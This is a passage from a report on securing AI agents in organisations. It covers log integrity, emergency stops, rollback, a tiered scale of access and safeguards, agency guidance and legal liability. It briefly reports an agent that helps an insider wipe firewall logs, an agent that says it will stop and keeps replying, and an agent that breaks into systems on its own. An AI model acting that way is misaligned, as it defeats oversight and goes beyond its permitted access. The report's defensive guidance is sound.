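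The agent also shouldn't be able to alter its own logs. The joint guidance describes an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments without write access to logs. They also acknowledge that agent logs can be so huge and repetitive that the few lines that matter are hard to find. The transcripts Apiiro found show that logs can also contain secrets, so the logs need the same protection as the data the agent reads.

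Operators need a way to stop an agent that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent under pressure from one researcher announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding. It had no way to mute anyone, so it replied again whenever somebody wrote to it. Revoking its credentials and cutting off its network access would have stopped it immediately. After the Epoch AI incident, Trajectory Labs said it would run all future experiments in a fully isolated environment with an emergency stop.

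The joint guidance also recommends keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can restore a system to a known good state. This works for wiki pages, database records and the agent's own settings, as long as somebody has tested the procedure in advance. Restoring an earlier version cannot recall an email that has reached a client or a file that strangers have downloaded, so sending messages and sharing files outside the organisation need the strongest checks beforehand.

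### A scale of access and authority

The scale below combines the joint guidance with the cases above, using examples from the engineering firm. No agency has published it in this form. Each row includes the safeguards of the rows before it.

| What the agent may do | Example | Safeguards to add |
|---|---|---|
| Read public material | Summarise new building regulations | Its own identity, a log, and no access to internal systems |
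| Read internal material that isn't sensitive | Answer questions about office procedures | Read-only access, corrected file permissions, and links to sources |
| Read private data and answer authorised staff | Summarise a client's contract | Access limited to what the person asking may open, short-lived credentials, and a block on outgoing connections |
| Make changes that the firm can undo | Update a project record | Write access to named fields only, earlier versions, and a tested way to restore them |
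| Act irreversibly on private data | Email a contract or pay an invoice | Approval that the software enforces, a list of permitted recipients, an emergency stop, and a second approver for large payments |

The scale doesn't account for who can write to the sources the agent reads. If strangers can, as with email, the firm should add the safeguards from the next row down. Because the assistant does several jobs, it also makes sense to place each one on the scale separately, rather than give the whole assistant the access that its most demanding job requires.

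The joint guidance recommends giving an agent little access at first, adding more as the organisation learns how it behaves, and being ready to remove access after failures. The firm might let the assistant only draft emails for the first few months. If staff rarely had to correct the recipient or remove something confidential, the firm could then let it send routine confirmations to existing clients.

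### Advice and binding rules

Much of this section draws on the newest joint guidance from national agencies, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is a web version of that guidance, last modified in September.

It recommends that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". That would stop most agents at the second row of the scale above. It would also rule out much of what companies buy assistants for, and it is in tension with the same document's advice on approving high-stakes actions. The recommendation is most useful as a default that companies should depart from only with good reason. The agencies also suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do, or whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

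NIST is still developing its advice. According to Shapira and colleagues, it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that prioritises agents' identity, authorisation and security. NIST's draft on agent identity covers some of the same topics. OWASP has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, separate from its general list.

These bodies agree that an organisation should know which agent did what, give each agent no more access than it needs, and enforce the limits outside the model. They differ more in coverage. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first with 65.3%. If that is a share of the maximum score, its average was about 1.96 out of 3, just below the researchers' minimum of 2. They used generative AI to draw up the threats, with expert review, so the ranking is only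 a rough guide. But it suggests that a company shouldn't assume any single checklist is complete.

All of this is advice, which a private company is generally free to ignore unless a contract or a regulator requires otherwise. Privacy law, however, is binding, and Shapira and colleagues note that many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive data such as health and financial details. The researchers leave open who is responsible when an agent discloses such data, but name two possibilities, the person who asked for it and whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards.

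Computer crime law is less clear too. According to 商傳媒, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act focuses on what a person intended, which makes it hard to apply to an agent that breaks into a system on its own. If the engineering firm's assistant sent an employee's medical records to a client by mistake, good safeguards might help the firm show it had taken reasonable care, but would not necessarily make the disclosure lawful.
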